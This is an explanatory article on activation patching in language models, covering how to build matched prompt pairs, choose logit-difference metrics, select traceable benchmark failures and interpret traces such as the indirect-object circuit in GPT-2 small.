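# Designing prompt pairs and behaviour metrics to locate capabilities inside language models

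## How patching between two prompts locates a behaviour

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in only one respect, copies some of the intermediate values from the first run into the second, and measures how much the second run's output changes. A large shift towards the first prompt's answer is evidence that the copied values carried the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does by the computations inside it. Some papers call the method, or close variants of it, causal tracing, interchange intervention or causal mediation analysis.

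Before patching, the researcher has to choose how the two prompts differ and which number, computed from the output, measures the behaviour. Both choices can affect which parts of the model appear important, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* by varying them on the same model and task.

### From prompt to next token

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token of the prompt starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to the vector at each position. The running total at a position is its residual stream, and for one layer the arithmetic is a plain sum:

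new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + MLP output

The final vector is the starting vector plus every addition along the way, so researchers can replace one addition and see the effect.

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. A head "attends to" a token when it gives that token a high weight. Heads cannot use information from later positions, which matters when interpreting patching results. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer is a small two-layer network that works on one position at a time, and its inner units are called neurons. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model used in much of this research,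 has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total. An activation is any intermediate value in a run, and a component is any part of the network whose activation a researcher can replace.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into one raw score per vocabulary token. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to 1:

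probability of token i = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all tokens j

Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes no probability, and the gap between two logits fixes the ratio of their probabilities. *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a tutorial notebook for TransformerLens, a software library that supports such experiments, gives an example from GPT-2 small. The prompt is an unfinished sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone not yet named. "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and "John" has one of 15.35, which softmax turns into probabilities of 70.07% and 4.54%. The gap is 2.74, and exp(2.74) is about 15.5, so "Mary" is about 15 times as probable as "John".

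### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda illustrate the procedure with factual recall. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher wants to know which components carry the information that the landmark is the Eiffel Tower.

The prompt on which the model shows the behaviour under study, here the answer "Paris", is the selected prompt. The matched prompt on which the behaviour is absent or different is the reference prompt. The behaviour metric, m, is a single number computed from the model's output. A common choice is a logit difference, in this case the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", which is high on the selected prompt and low on the reference prompt. The experiment then takes three runs:

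1. Run the model on the selected prompt, store its activations and record m.
2. Run the model on the reference prompt without interfering and record m.
3. Run the model on the reference prompt again, but at one component overwrite the activation with the stored one from the first run. Let the rest of the computation proceed as usual and record m.

The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest, such as each attention head, and plots the effects in a map called the trace. The model recomputes everything after the patch, so the effect of patching a head includes both what the head adds directly to the output and what it changes in later components.

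Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) show a single patch on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets non-experts run such experiments. Their prompts are the same two sentences with "the city of" at the end. They copy the layer-20 residual stream at "Tower" into the Colosseum run at "um", the last of the four tokens in "Colosseum". The next token changes from "Rome" to "Paris", so the copied vector was enough to produce the other answer in this sentence. Lincroft and colleagues point out that one such patch does not establish that the information is only there, or that the same place matters for another pair of prompts. Researchers therefore repeat the patch across layers, positions and many prompt pairs.

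Most papers call the selected prompt "clean" and the reference prompt "corrupted", although a corrupted prompt is often a good sentence, like the one about the Colosseum. Other names depend on the direction of copying. Lincroft and colleagues use "source" and "target". The practical guide *How to use and interpret activation patching* uses "source" and "destination", and notes that researchers working on interchange interventions call the destination the "base". In the three runs above, the selected prompt is the source ("denoising"), but researchers also copy from the reference prompt into the selected run ("noising"), which makes the reference prompt the source.

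### The normalised effect

A raw change in m is hard to compare across prompts, because some pairs start further apart than others. Researchers therefore usually report the share of the gap that a patch closes:

normalised effect = (m patched − m reference) / (m selected − m reference)

A value of 0 means that the patch did not change m, and 1 means that it restored m to its level on the selected prompt. Most effects lie between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside this range. For example, a patch that pushes m further from its level on the selected prompt has a negative effect.

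Let m be the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the TransformerLens notebook, GPT-2 small gives m = 3.337 on the selected prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and m = −3.202 on the reference prompt, where Mary gives the bag instead. The gap is 6.539. Suppose that patching one head into the reference run raises m to −1.2 (an invented figure). The normalised effect is (−1.2 + 3.202) / 6.539, or about 0.31, and the model still prefers "John", but less strongly. If the patch raised m to 0, the model would favour neither name and the effect would be 0.49. So on a symmetric pair like this one, a patch can score nearly one half just by removing the model's preference for the reference answer.

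### Where the method comes from

The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for measuring how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, a drug may cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which itself affects the disease. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. They changed "The nurse said that" to "The man said that" and measured the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she", which rose from about 0.14 to about 13.1. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used the three runs described above, but made the reference run by adding random noise to the subject's tokens. Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability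 for the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single residual-stream state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, a normalised effect of 0.47 when calculated as a ratio of averages. Later that year, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, moved from single sites to a whole mechanism, tracing one grammatical task through GPT-2 small head by head.

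### The indirect-object task

Indirect object identification has become the standard test case for patching methods. Given the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model should continue with "Mary". The subject, "John", occurs twice, and the indirect object, "Mary", occurs once. A model can get the right answer by finding the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

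GPT-2 small does this well. Over 100,000 sentences from 15 templates, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in favour of the indirect object, and the indirect object outscored the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task because the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and earlier work offers a mechanism for comparison. It reports a lower accuracy for GPT-2 small, 79.7%, presumably because the right name must outscore every other token in the vocabulary, not just the other name.

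Wang and colleagues traced the responsible heads backwards from the output. They used path patching, a variant in which the replaced activation reaches only chosen later components, not everything downstream. They took the replacement activations from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. They looked first for heads whose output directly changes the logit difference, then for heads that change where the first group attends, and so on. They found 26 heads of seven types. In the table, "the end" is the final token of the prompt.

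| Head type | Works at | Attends to | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | copy information about "John" one position along |
| Duplicate token heads | the second "John" | the first "John" | signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first stood |
| Induction heads | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | give the same signal, with the help of the previous token heads |
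| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | the end | the second "John" | steer the name mover heads away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | the end | mainly "Mary" | copy the name they attend to and so raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | the end | mainly "Mary" | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | the end | varies from head to head | copy the name when the name mover heads are out of action |

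The last two types complicate every method that judges a component by the change it makes. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over the copying. The two negative name mover heads work against the right answer, so removing their normal contribution improves the score. It is unclear why a model would learn such heads, but Wang and colleagues speculate that they limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

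### A trace follows the difference between the prompts

When only the giver changes between the two prompts, from John to Mary, the prompts are identical up to the comma. Attention heads cannot use later tokens, so every activation at those early positions is the same in both runs. Patching there replaces a value with itself and has exactly zero effect. Yet the name mover heads copy the answer from the "Mary" in the first clause. A zero in the trace means that a site does not distinguish the two prompts, but the site may still be essential to the task.

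This holds for everything the prompts share. Both are in English, contain a repeated name, and call for a name next. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, stresses that a trace of this pair reveals nothing about how the model recognises the kind of sentence it is in. He says this is deliberate, because holding the rest constant lets patching isolate one part of the computation from the many others that run on the same input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* makes the same point with "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that deal with the person, but not those that register only that the answer should be a country.

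Changing the reference prompt changes which part of a behaviour patching can locate. The guide pairs "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" to find what handles the landmark, or with an Italian version of the sentence to find what handles the language. A pair that differed in "in the city of" and "in the country of" would show what determines which fact about the landmark the model retrieves. Wang and colleagues similarly used reference sentences with three different names, so the prompts also differed in whether a name was repeated.

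The metric further narrows the set of components that patching identifies. If the metric is the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John", a component that adds the same amount to both does not change it, however much the component's activation varies between the two prompts. The metric therefore excludes components that only prepare the model to output a name, which is appropriate for studying how the model chooses between the two names. A researcher studying why the model outputs a name at all would need a different metric.

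Patching one component at a time can miss some of the components that carry the difference between the two prompts. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small's attention heads individually, swapping the giver's name and using the logit difference as the metric. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. This detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name mover heads. They think recovering the full set takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

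Finding where information sits also doesn't show what the model computes with it. When Nanda patched the residual stream position by position on the John and Mary pair, the effect stayed at the giver's name after the comma through the early layers, shifted around layers 7 and 8, and then appeared at the last token. The S-inhibition heads are in those two layers, so the result fits the mechanism in the table. It would fit equally well if heads in those layers carried the name "John" itself to the last token and the model worked out only there which name to exclude. Swapping the giver changes both which name is repeated and where that name first appeared, so this pair cannot separate the two signals. Wang and colleagues had to run further experiments, keeping one signal and inverting the other, to establish that the S-inhibition heads pass on both and that position has the larger effect.

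## Selecting benchmark items that can be traced

A benchmark score is the share of test items that a model gets right. On many current benchmarks, the model writes a long answer to each item, and a program or a person grades the finished text. Researchers can't trace such a score directly. The model produces one token per run, so the grade for a 200-token answer depends on 200 runs. The grade also changes only in steps, so it stays the same when a patch doubles the probability of the right answer but leaves it in second place.

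Researchers therefore replace the grade with a single decision, at a position where two tokens lead to different outcomes. The experiment needs the text up to that position, a target token and a rival token, and the metric m is the logit difference between the two tokens. The template supplies the text and both tokens for the sentence about John and Mary, but researchers have to find them in a benchmark item.

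*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of failures in small language models, gives an example. A user asks for a travel itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style and forbids commas. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, writes "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, which breaks the rule whatever follows. The text to trace is the prompt plus those seven words, the target is the comma, and the rival is "and". This narrows the question from why the model ignores instructions to why it writes a comma here instead of "and".

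The general procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model with greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token, so that the run is repeatable.
2. Find the earliest token that decides the outcome.
3. Choose a rival token that leads to the other outcome, and check this by substituting it and letting the model continue.
4. Compute the logit difference between target and rival, and require a minimum margin.
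5. Discard every item that fails a step, and count the losses at each one.

### Finding the deciding token in free text

Tan and colleagues collected 926 model failures on four benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, MATH contains mathematics problems, and EvalPlus tests code generation. GAIA2 places a model in a simulated environment with apps such as a calendar and a file system, where it must complete multi-step tasks. GAIA2 inputs average 12,374 tokens, compared with 54 to 169 for the other three benchmarks. The GAIA2 failures came from Qwen3-4B and the rest from Qwen3-0.6B.

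To find the deciding token, Tan and colleagues numbered the tokens in each failed answer and asked four large language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) to propose the first erroneous one. On GAIA2, this meant the first token that committed the agent to an action after which it could no longer fulfil the request, such as the start of a wrong tool name. Human annotators then checked the cases in which at least two of the four models agreed, and corrected the choice where necessary.

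For the three benchmarks with published agreement figures, at least two models placed the decision point within three tokens of each other in 87% to 89% of cases, and annotators approved 86% to 97% of those proposals. Agreement on the exact token was lower, at 74% on IFEval, 57% on EvalPlus and 56% on MATH, but far above the chance levels of 1% to 8%. Tracing requires the exact token because moving the decision point by one token changes the preceding text and the plausible next tokens, so a human still needs to correct approximate matches.

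The decision point can also depend on whether the model writes out intermediate reasoning before answering. Tan and colleagues switched off this reasoning mode for every benchmark except GAIA2. When they switched it back on for 21 IFEval cases, the target and rival changed in four, and in one other case the model never stopped generating.

To find the rival, they looked through the model's ten highest-scoring tokens at the decision point and took the highest-ranked one that would repair the answer. If none would, they looked at the top ten from a larger model in the same family, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. In every case, replacing the target with the rival had to return the answer to a correct course. Otherwise, the rival might just begin another wrong answer, and the logit difference would not show why the model failed.

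The table shows the share of failures lost at each step and the share kept.

| Benchmark | Failures | Answer never ended | No deciding token | No valid rival | Margin too small | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 265 | 17.3% | 0% | 67.3% | 1.9% | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | 300 | 12% | 5% | 68% | 0% | 17.0% |
| MATH | 91 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 37.7% | 13.3% | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | 270 | 0% | 43.3% | 36.8% | 0% | 19.6% |

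These figures are not fully consistent, so the percentages are best treated as approximate. On IFEval, subtracting the losses leaves 13.5%, not 20.8%, and an appendix lists 57 kept cases across IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, while the rates in the table imply about 145. Even so, most failures clearly dropped out on every benchmark, and the margin was rarely the reason. On IFEval and GAIA2, about two thirds of the failures had no single-token repair that the model could carry through.

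### How large the margin should be

Tan and colleagues kept an item only if the target's logit exceeded the rival's by more than 1. Running a model at lower numerical precision can shift each logit by up to about 0.5, so rounding alone might reverse a smaller preference. A difference of 1 also makes the target about 2.7 times as probable as the rival, which is a large enough preference to be worth explaining.

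A patching experiment needs a second margin, because the normalised effect divides by the gap in m between the two prompts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, interprets the ratio only when this gap is positive and not too small. If numerical error shifts m by 0.1 in the patched run, the normalised effect changes by 0.025 when the gap is 4, but by 0.5 when the gap is 0.2, which is enough to make a component look important. The gap can be small even when the selected prompt has a wide margin, because m may be almost as high on the reference prompt.

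Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, filtered for both. They patched two mixture-of-experts models, where each layer has many parallel MLPs, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Their items came from CounterFact, a set of factual statements that Meng and colleagues developed for their work on locating facts. One prompt is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the target and "Milan" as the rival. Lu and colleagues kept an item only if both answers were single tokens, m was at least 1.0 on the intact prompt, and adding noise to the subject lowered m by at least 0.5.

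### What the attributions explained

Tan and colleagues' selection procedure would work equally well for a patching study, but they used layer-wise relevance propagation instead, which works on a single prompt without a reference run. It passes the logit difference backwards from the output through the layers, assigning each internal state a share. In AttnLRP, their variant, a state's share is roughly its value multiplied by the rate at which the logit difference changes with it, with modified rules for some parts of the network. A positive share supports the erroneous target, and a negative share supports the rival. Tan and colleagues note that matched prompt pairs are often hard to construct for real failures, and they needed a method that could handle long inputs.

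Relevance shares describe one run, so on their own they don't show what would happen if an activation were different. Tan and colleagues tested them on 60 failures by masking the prompt's tokens in order of relevance until the erroneous token was no longer the model's first choice. This took 1.7 tokens on average and succeeded every time, while a plain gradient method took 3.7 tokens and succeeded 96.7% of the time. The test supports the ranking of input tokens, but it doesn't show that the model then gave the right answer, or which internal components were responsible.

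On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, a relevance map over the input tokens was enough to explain most of the kept failures. Most commonly, the model gave too little weight to a relevant word. In the itinerary example, the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, as it did in Qwen3-4B but not in Qwen3-0.6B. In other cases, especially on EvalPlus and GAIA2, the model gave too much weight to an irrelevant token.

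Some failures became clear only when Tan and colleagues followed relevance from layer to layer. In one, the model should have opened its answer with double angle brackets but wrote "First", with a logit difference of 5.25. Support for the brackets jumped at layer 16 and briefly exceeded support for "First", but several later layers put "First" back ahead. On MATH, a substantial share of failures still could not be explained. For example, the model had written that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4 and chose 0 as the next digit, where 1 was correct. Relevance summed over whole internal states did not show how the multiplication went wrong, and Tan and colleagues think that finding out would require examining individual neurons.

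People also have to judge whether a map "explains" a failure. Two annotators agreed on this in 71% of IFEval cases, 50% of MATH cases and 47% of EvalPlus cases before discussing their categories. After discussion, they agreed on 88% of 34 EvalPlus cases.

Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the IFEval failures of the 0.6B model. The larger models corrected most of them, and the instruction now counted against the error. In the uncorrected cases, relevance hardly changed with model size. Failures from an early checkpoint of Olmo-3-7B-Think showed a similar improvement at later checkpoints. Selection probably accounts for part of both trends. The items were chosen because the small model or the early checkpoint got them wrong by more than 1 logit, so a different model would tend to do better on them even if it were no better overall. The comparison also excluded items that only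 the larger model got wrong.

### Turning an item into multiple choice

Many of these losses come from free text, where the deciding token may be ambiguous or missing. A researcher can avoid searching for that token by rewriting the item as multiple choice. The prompt gives the question, lists the possible answers as A to D, and ends with "Answer:", so the next token should be a letter. This fixes the decision point and makes every answer one token long, and m is the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the rival's letter. For an item the model failed, a sensible rival is the wrong answer it gave in free text.

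The new format brings a new source of error. A model may favour a letter, or a place in the list, whatever answer stands there. With two options, swapping them separates the two influences. Let c be the model's preference for the right answer and b its preference for the letter A, and assume that the two simply add:

- right answer at A: m₁ = c + b
- right answer at B: m₂ = c − b

It follows that c = (m₁ + m₂) / 2 and b = (m₁ − m₂) / 2. For an invented item with m₁ = 3 and m₂ = −1, the preference for the right answer is 1 and the preference for the letter A is 2. The item easily passes a margin of 1 in the first order, so a researcher who saw only that order would keep it. A trace of that item could highlight components that favour the letter A and have nothing to do with the question.

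With four options, the usual remedy is to rotate the list, moving the last option to the front each time, so that each answer appears once under each letter. Averaging m over the four rotations cancels any fixed preference for a letter, because the right answer and the rival each appear under that letter once. Rotation does not balance which of the two comes first. For example, if the rival directly follows the right answer in the original list, it comes later in three of the four rotations. Adding the four rotations of the reversed list corrects this imbalance. The strictest filter keeps an item only if m exceeds the margin in every order. The researcher then traces each order and averages the normalised effects. Both prompts of a pair must list the options in the same order, or the trace will also reflect the difference in order.

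Converting an item to multiple choice also changes the task. The model only has to recognise an answer and connect it to a letter, rather than produce the answer itself, and some of the components in the trace will be making that connection. A model that gets a digit wrong while calculating might still recognise the right result in a list. The letter it picks can also differ from the answer it would write out. A multiple-choice trace is therefore evidence about how the model chooses between displayed options, and its relevance to the original benchmark needs a separate check.

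### Right answers with different causes

A model can answer correctly for reasons unrelated to the capability under study. Letter preference is one such reason, and factual prompts introduce several others, even when the answer is a single token and the margin is wide. A model may complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it has stored the fact, or because the name sounds Swedish. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) presents PRISM, a procedure for separating such cases before tracing. PRISM builds a different dataset for each model because models differ in what they have memorised.

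PRISM applies three tests to a prompt and the model's prediction:

- **Fact completion.** The prompt must name a subject and a relation, and the prediction must be of the right type, such as a place for a question about birthplace.
- **Confidence.** The prediction must be among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the prompt. A prediction that appears for only one paraphrase counts as a guess.
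- **No shortcut.** The prediction must not follow from a superficial cue. One check replaces the subject with "She" or "It" and looks for the same answer among the top ten. Another asks the model in which country or city the name is common. The last looks for the answer inside the subject's own name.

Saynova and colleagues used the Wikipedia page views of a fact's subject, with a threshold of 1,000, to judge whether a model is likely to have memorised the fact. For the shortcut cases, they used invented names, since the model cannot have memorised anything about them. They then traced GPT-2 XL on 1,000 items of each kind, using the noise method of Meng and colleagues and restoring MLP layer outputs.

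| Case | Items | Example and GPT-2 XL's prediction | Where restoring mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | well-known subjects; confident, correct, no cue found | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore | middle layers, last token of the subject |
| Shortcut | invented names; confident, one kind of cue found | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of": Ukraine | no decisive position |
| Guesswork | little-known subjects; answer appears for one paraphrase | "Joseph Clay was originally from": Ohio | late layers, last token of the prompt |
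| Generic text | Wikipedia sentences that continue with an ordinary word | "Walker added an immense amount of material to the": book | late layers, last token of the prompt |

Only exact recall produced a peak in the middle MLP layers at the end of the subject, the pattern that Meng and colleagues had interpreted as a sign of stored facts. But when Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 recall items with 340 shortcut items and 330 guesses, the average trace also showed that peak, although two thirds of the items did not show it clearly on their own. This can happen whenever one group has much stronger effects than the others. For example, a site with an effect of 0.45 on a third of the items and none on the rest would have an average effect of 0.15, which may still be the highest point in the trace.

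In a separate experiment that also distinguished the cases, Saynova and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject. The probability of the prediction fell by up to about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and 7% for generic text, and hardly at all for the invented names. A small classifier given only the trace values at three token positions identified the case correctly 72% to 78% of the time, depending on the model, where chance would be 25%. Traces of Llama 2 7B and 13B supported the same conclusions as those of GPT-2 XL.

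How much this affects earlier work depends on how mixed the datasets were. In a preprint of the paper, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) examined the 1,209 CounterFact statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. For 510 of them, the answer also followed from a cue in the prompt or the name. These are only possible shortcuts, because finding a cue does not prove that the model used it. Only about 478 statements passed both the popularity threshold and the shortcut checks. Some of these may be guesses, which the researchers could not test for because CounterFact has one phrasing per fact.

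PRISM's own labels are imperfect too. Saynova and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL made 1,771 confident predictions about invented names for which no check detected a cue, so the checks miss some shortcuts. The recall items also have famous subjects while the shortcut items have invented names, so the cases differ in more than how the model reaches its answer. Even within the same case, traces differed between high- and low-probability predictions. Some of the contrast between cases may therefore come from familiarity or probability. Whatever the cause, items that all count as correct can still give traces too different to average.

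### What the kept items represent

Some selection is unavoidable, because there is nothing to restore if the model lacks the behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the usual workflow for finding a circuit as starting with a behaviour that the model performs well, so that the mechanism is reliably present. But each filter changes the population that the result describes. A margin removes close decisions, and a single-token rule removes answers that the tokenizer splits. Tan and colleagues' recovery rule removes failures in which errors accumulate over many steps, as well as those in which no starting token could have led the model to the right answer. These two kinds of failure may include much of what makes a benchmark hard.

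The kept items also differ from model to model. Lu and colleagues went through 390 CounterFact records to find 256 usable ones for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base (a yield of 65.6%) and 581 to find the same number for Mixtral-8x7B (44.1%). Mixtral's set contained 26 facts about people's native languages, and Qwen3's contained 16. Such differences can change the average effect. In Qwen3, restoring one expert in layer 44 raised m by an average of 0.463 over 128 facts that had not been used to choose that expert. The average rise was only 0.018 on the seven facts about genre, but 1.387 on the five about where a person worked. These groups are tiny, but a filter that kept more facts of one type would change the overall average even if the model stayed the same. Lu and colleagues therefore treat their two models as separate case studies, not as a controlled comparison.

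They also checked whether their cut-offs had produced the result, by halving both margins and collecting 512 items per model. Only 15 of the 256 items in the new validation set had been in the old one. The selected expert in Qwen3 again restored more than other active experts in its layer, and the selected expert in Mixtral again did not. This is good evidence that the exact cut-offs did not matter, but it does not show what happens on facts with longer answers or facts that the model barely knows.

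A filter sometimes rejects every candidate prompt. In *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how language models close brackets, no reference prompts passed the filter for some combinations of model and sub-task. The researchers relaxed the filter for those combinations so that they could still include them in the comparison. However, the results there rest on a different kind of prompt, and the lower bound of the study's faithfulness score holds only where the prompts passed the original filter.

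Discarded items have no trace, so researchers cannot directly check whether they would have given the same result. But they can compare kept and discarded items on known properties such as length, topic and the model's accuracy, and report how many items were lost at each step. Tan and colleagues tried three other rivals in each of 12 cases and found that on average 7.5 of the ten most influential input tokens stayed the same. This suggests that the choice of rival matters little in cases that have a valid one, but the test did not cover failures that had none.

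The losses also limit what can be claimed. Tan and colleagues checked 20 of the kept IFEval cases and attributed 70% solely to too little weight on relevant words. If that share holds for all the kept cases, this cause accounts for 0.70 × 20.8%, or about 15%, of the IFEval failures they collected. The cause of most of the others is unknown, so the data don't show that most IFEval failures come from neglected instructions. They support a claim only about failures that a single token could repair.

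## Designing the reference prompt

The reference prompt determines what a patching experiment can find, because a trace shows only what differs between the two runs. The three Colosseum pairs from *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrate this. For each pair, the table adds the two answers whose logits would be compared.

| Selected prompt | Reference prompt | What changes | Answers compared |
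|---|---|---|---|
| "The Colosseum is in" | "The Louvre is in" | the landmark | "Rome" and "Paris" |
| "The Colosseum is in" | "Il Colosseo è dentro" | the language | "Rome" and "Roma" |
| "The Colosseum is in the city of" | "The Colosseum is in the country of" | the requested attribute | "Rome" and "Italy" |

A component that retrieves the Colosseum's location should have a clear effect in the landmark pair but could have no effect in the language pair, because the model may retrieve the fact the same way in both languages.

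The Italian sentence also shows how a pair can go wrong. "Dentro" means "inside", so the sentence leads to a city name less naturally than the English one, and m might change for that reason alone. "Il Colosseo si trova a" is better Italian, but it is longer than "The Colosseum is in", so the two runs are harder to align.

### Requirements for a matched pair

A good reference prompt meets five requirements:

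1. It differs from the selected prompt in one property. If two properties change, the trace cannot show which of them a component responds to.
2. It has the same number of tokens. Patching normally copies an activation to the same position in the other run, so one extra token puts every later position out of step. For the same reason, a study of how an irrelevant number sways a model's estimate needs a control sentence of matching length.
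3. It is natural text, of the kind the model met in training. Otherwise the model may process it in an unusual way.
4. It has a known rival answer, so that the logit difference compares two meaningful tokens.
5. It changes the behaviour of the model under study. The researcher has to measure this, because a difference that is obvious to a reader may not affect the model.

Linguists have long used minimal pairs, sentences that differ in a single feature. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapts such pairs for interventions on language models. It starts from SyntaxGym, a set of grammar tests that check, for example, whether a model gives "is" a higher probability than "are" after "The author near the senators". The grammatical and ungrammatical versions are identical up to the verb the model must predict, so the prompts contain no difference to patch. *CausalGym* therefore pairs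 "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", with "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". Both are grammatical, and only the number of the subject changes, while the distracting noun "senators" stays the same.

SyntaxGym has fewer than 50 items per test, too few for many interpretability methods. Arora and colleagues turned the items into templates, removed by hand any options that would give doubtful sentences, and recombined the remaining words in each slot. The resulting dataset covers 29 tasks, each with 400 pairs for fitting a method and 100 for testing it. Words in the same slot can have different numbers of tokens, so the researchers aligned the two runs at the last token of each slot. This is a reasonable workaround when equal length is impossible, although the other tokens in a slot then have no exact counterpart.

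A carefully constructed pair can still fail the fifth requirement. On these tasks, the average accuracy of the Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order, rose from 62% for the smallest model to 89% for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. A pair that works for a large model may therefore produce no behaviour to trace in a small one.

### Three edits of the indirect-object sentence

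Names appear in three places in the sentence about John and Mary, and a researcher can change any of them. Zhang and Nanda found that this choice greatly affects which heads patching detects in GPT-2 small. In each row below, the selected prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to".

| Edit | Reference prompt | Rival answer | Heads detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the repeated name | "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to" | "John" | three of four S-inhibition heads, both negative name movers, one of three name movers |
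| Change the first two names | "When Alice and Bob went to the store, John gave the bag to" | none that is clearly right | all three name movers, with almost every variant of the method |
| Replace all names | "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave the bag to" | none that is clearly right | negative name movers (the only type reported for this edit) |

Swapping the repeated name leaves both names in the first clause. The prompts then differ in which name occurs twice, which is exactly the information the S-inhibition heads pass on. The previous token heads are also part of the mechanism, but they cannot appear in the trace because they act at the token after the first "John", before the prompts diverge.

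When the first two names change, "Mary" no longer appears in the reference prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head can still steer the name movers towards the second name in the first clause, but that name is now "Bob". Restoring a name mover, by contrast, brings in "Mary" from the selected run, which probably explains why the name movers stand out here. In Zhang and Nanda's similar account, swapping the repeated name traces the right answer's identity or position, while changing the first two names shows where the model processes the names themselves.

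This edit breaks the first requirement because no name occurs twice. A tidier version is "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Alice gave the bag to". It keeps the repetition and the positions, changes only the names, and has a known competing answer, "Bob".

Replacing all three names with unrelated ones changes the most. This broad contrast suited Wang and colleagues' search for the whole mechanism because it could reveal any head that depends on a name or on its repetition. However, it could not show which of the two a head depended on.

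The practical guide recommends small edits for exploring a mechanism and a wide range of edits for confirming one. It illustrates the use of small edits with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the two words together. If both words change, the head and the neuron both receive different input. If only "Peace" changes, the head still copies "Nobel", but the neuron's activation changes. Comparing the two cases shows which component depends on which word.

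### Gaussian noise instead of different words

Writing matched prompts takes work, and some subjects have no obvious counterpart of the same length. Meng and colleagues avoid this problem by adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the network. Zhang and Nanda drew the noise from a normal distribution with a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. They compared the results with token replacement, which swaps the key words for similar ones of the same length.

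The factual recall experiments used 145 pairs of prompts built from the dataset of Meng and colleagues. They patched GPT-2 XL at the last token of the subject, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. The patching effect peaked clearly around layer 16 when the prompt was corrupted with noise, but the peak hardly stood out when tokens were replaced instead. Across different numbers of restored layers, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with token replacement, whether measured by probability or logit difference.

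The two methods also disagreed on the indirect-object task. Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John", either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", and averaged over 500 prompts. These are the heads they detected when the metric was the probability of the right answer:

| Head type | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
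| S-inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Neither column is clearly better. Replacement missed a negative name mover because of a weakness of probability as a metric. With the logit difference, the two methods' counts agreed for four of the five types of head. The choice of corruption therefore mattered less for this task with a suitable metric, though the two methods still detected different sets of heads.

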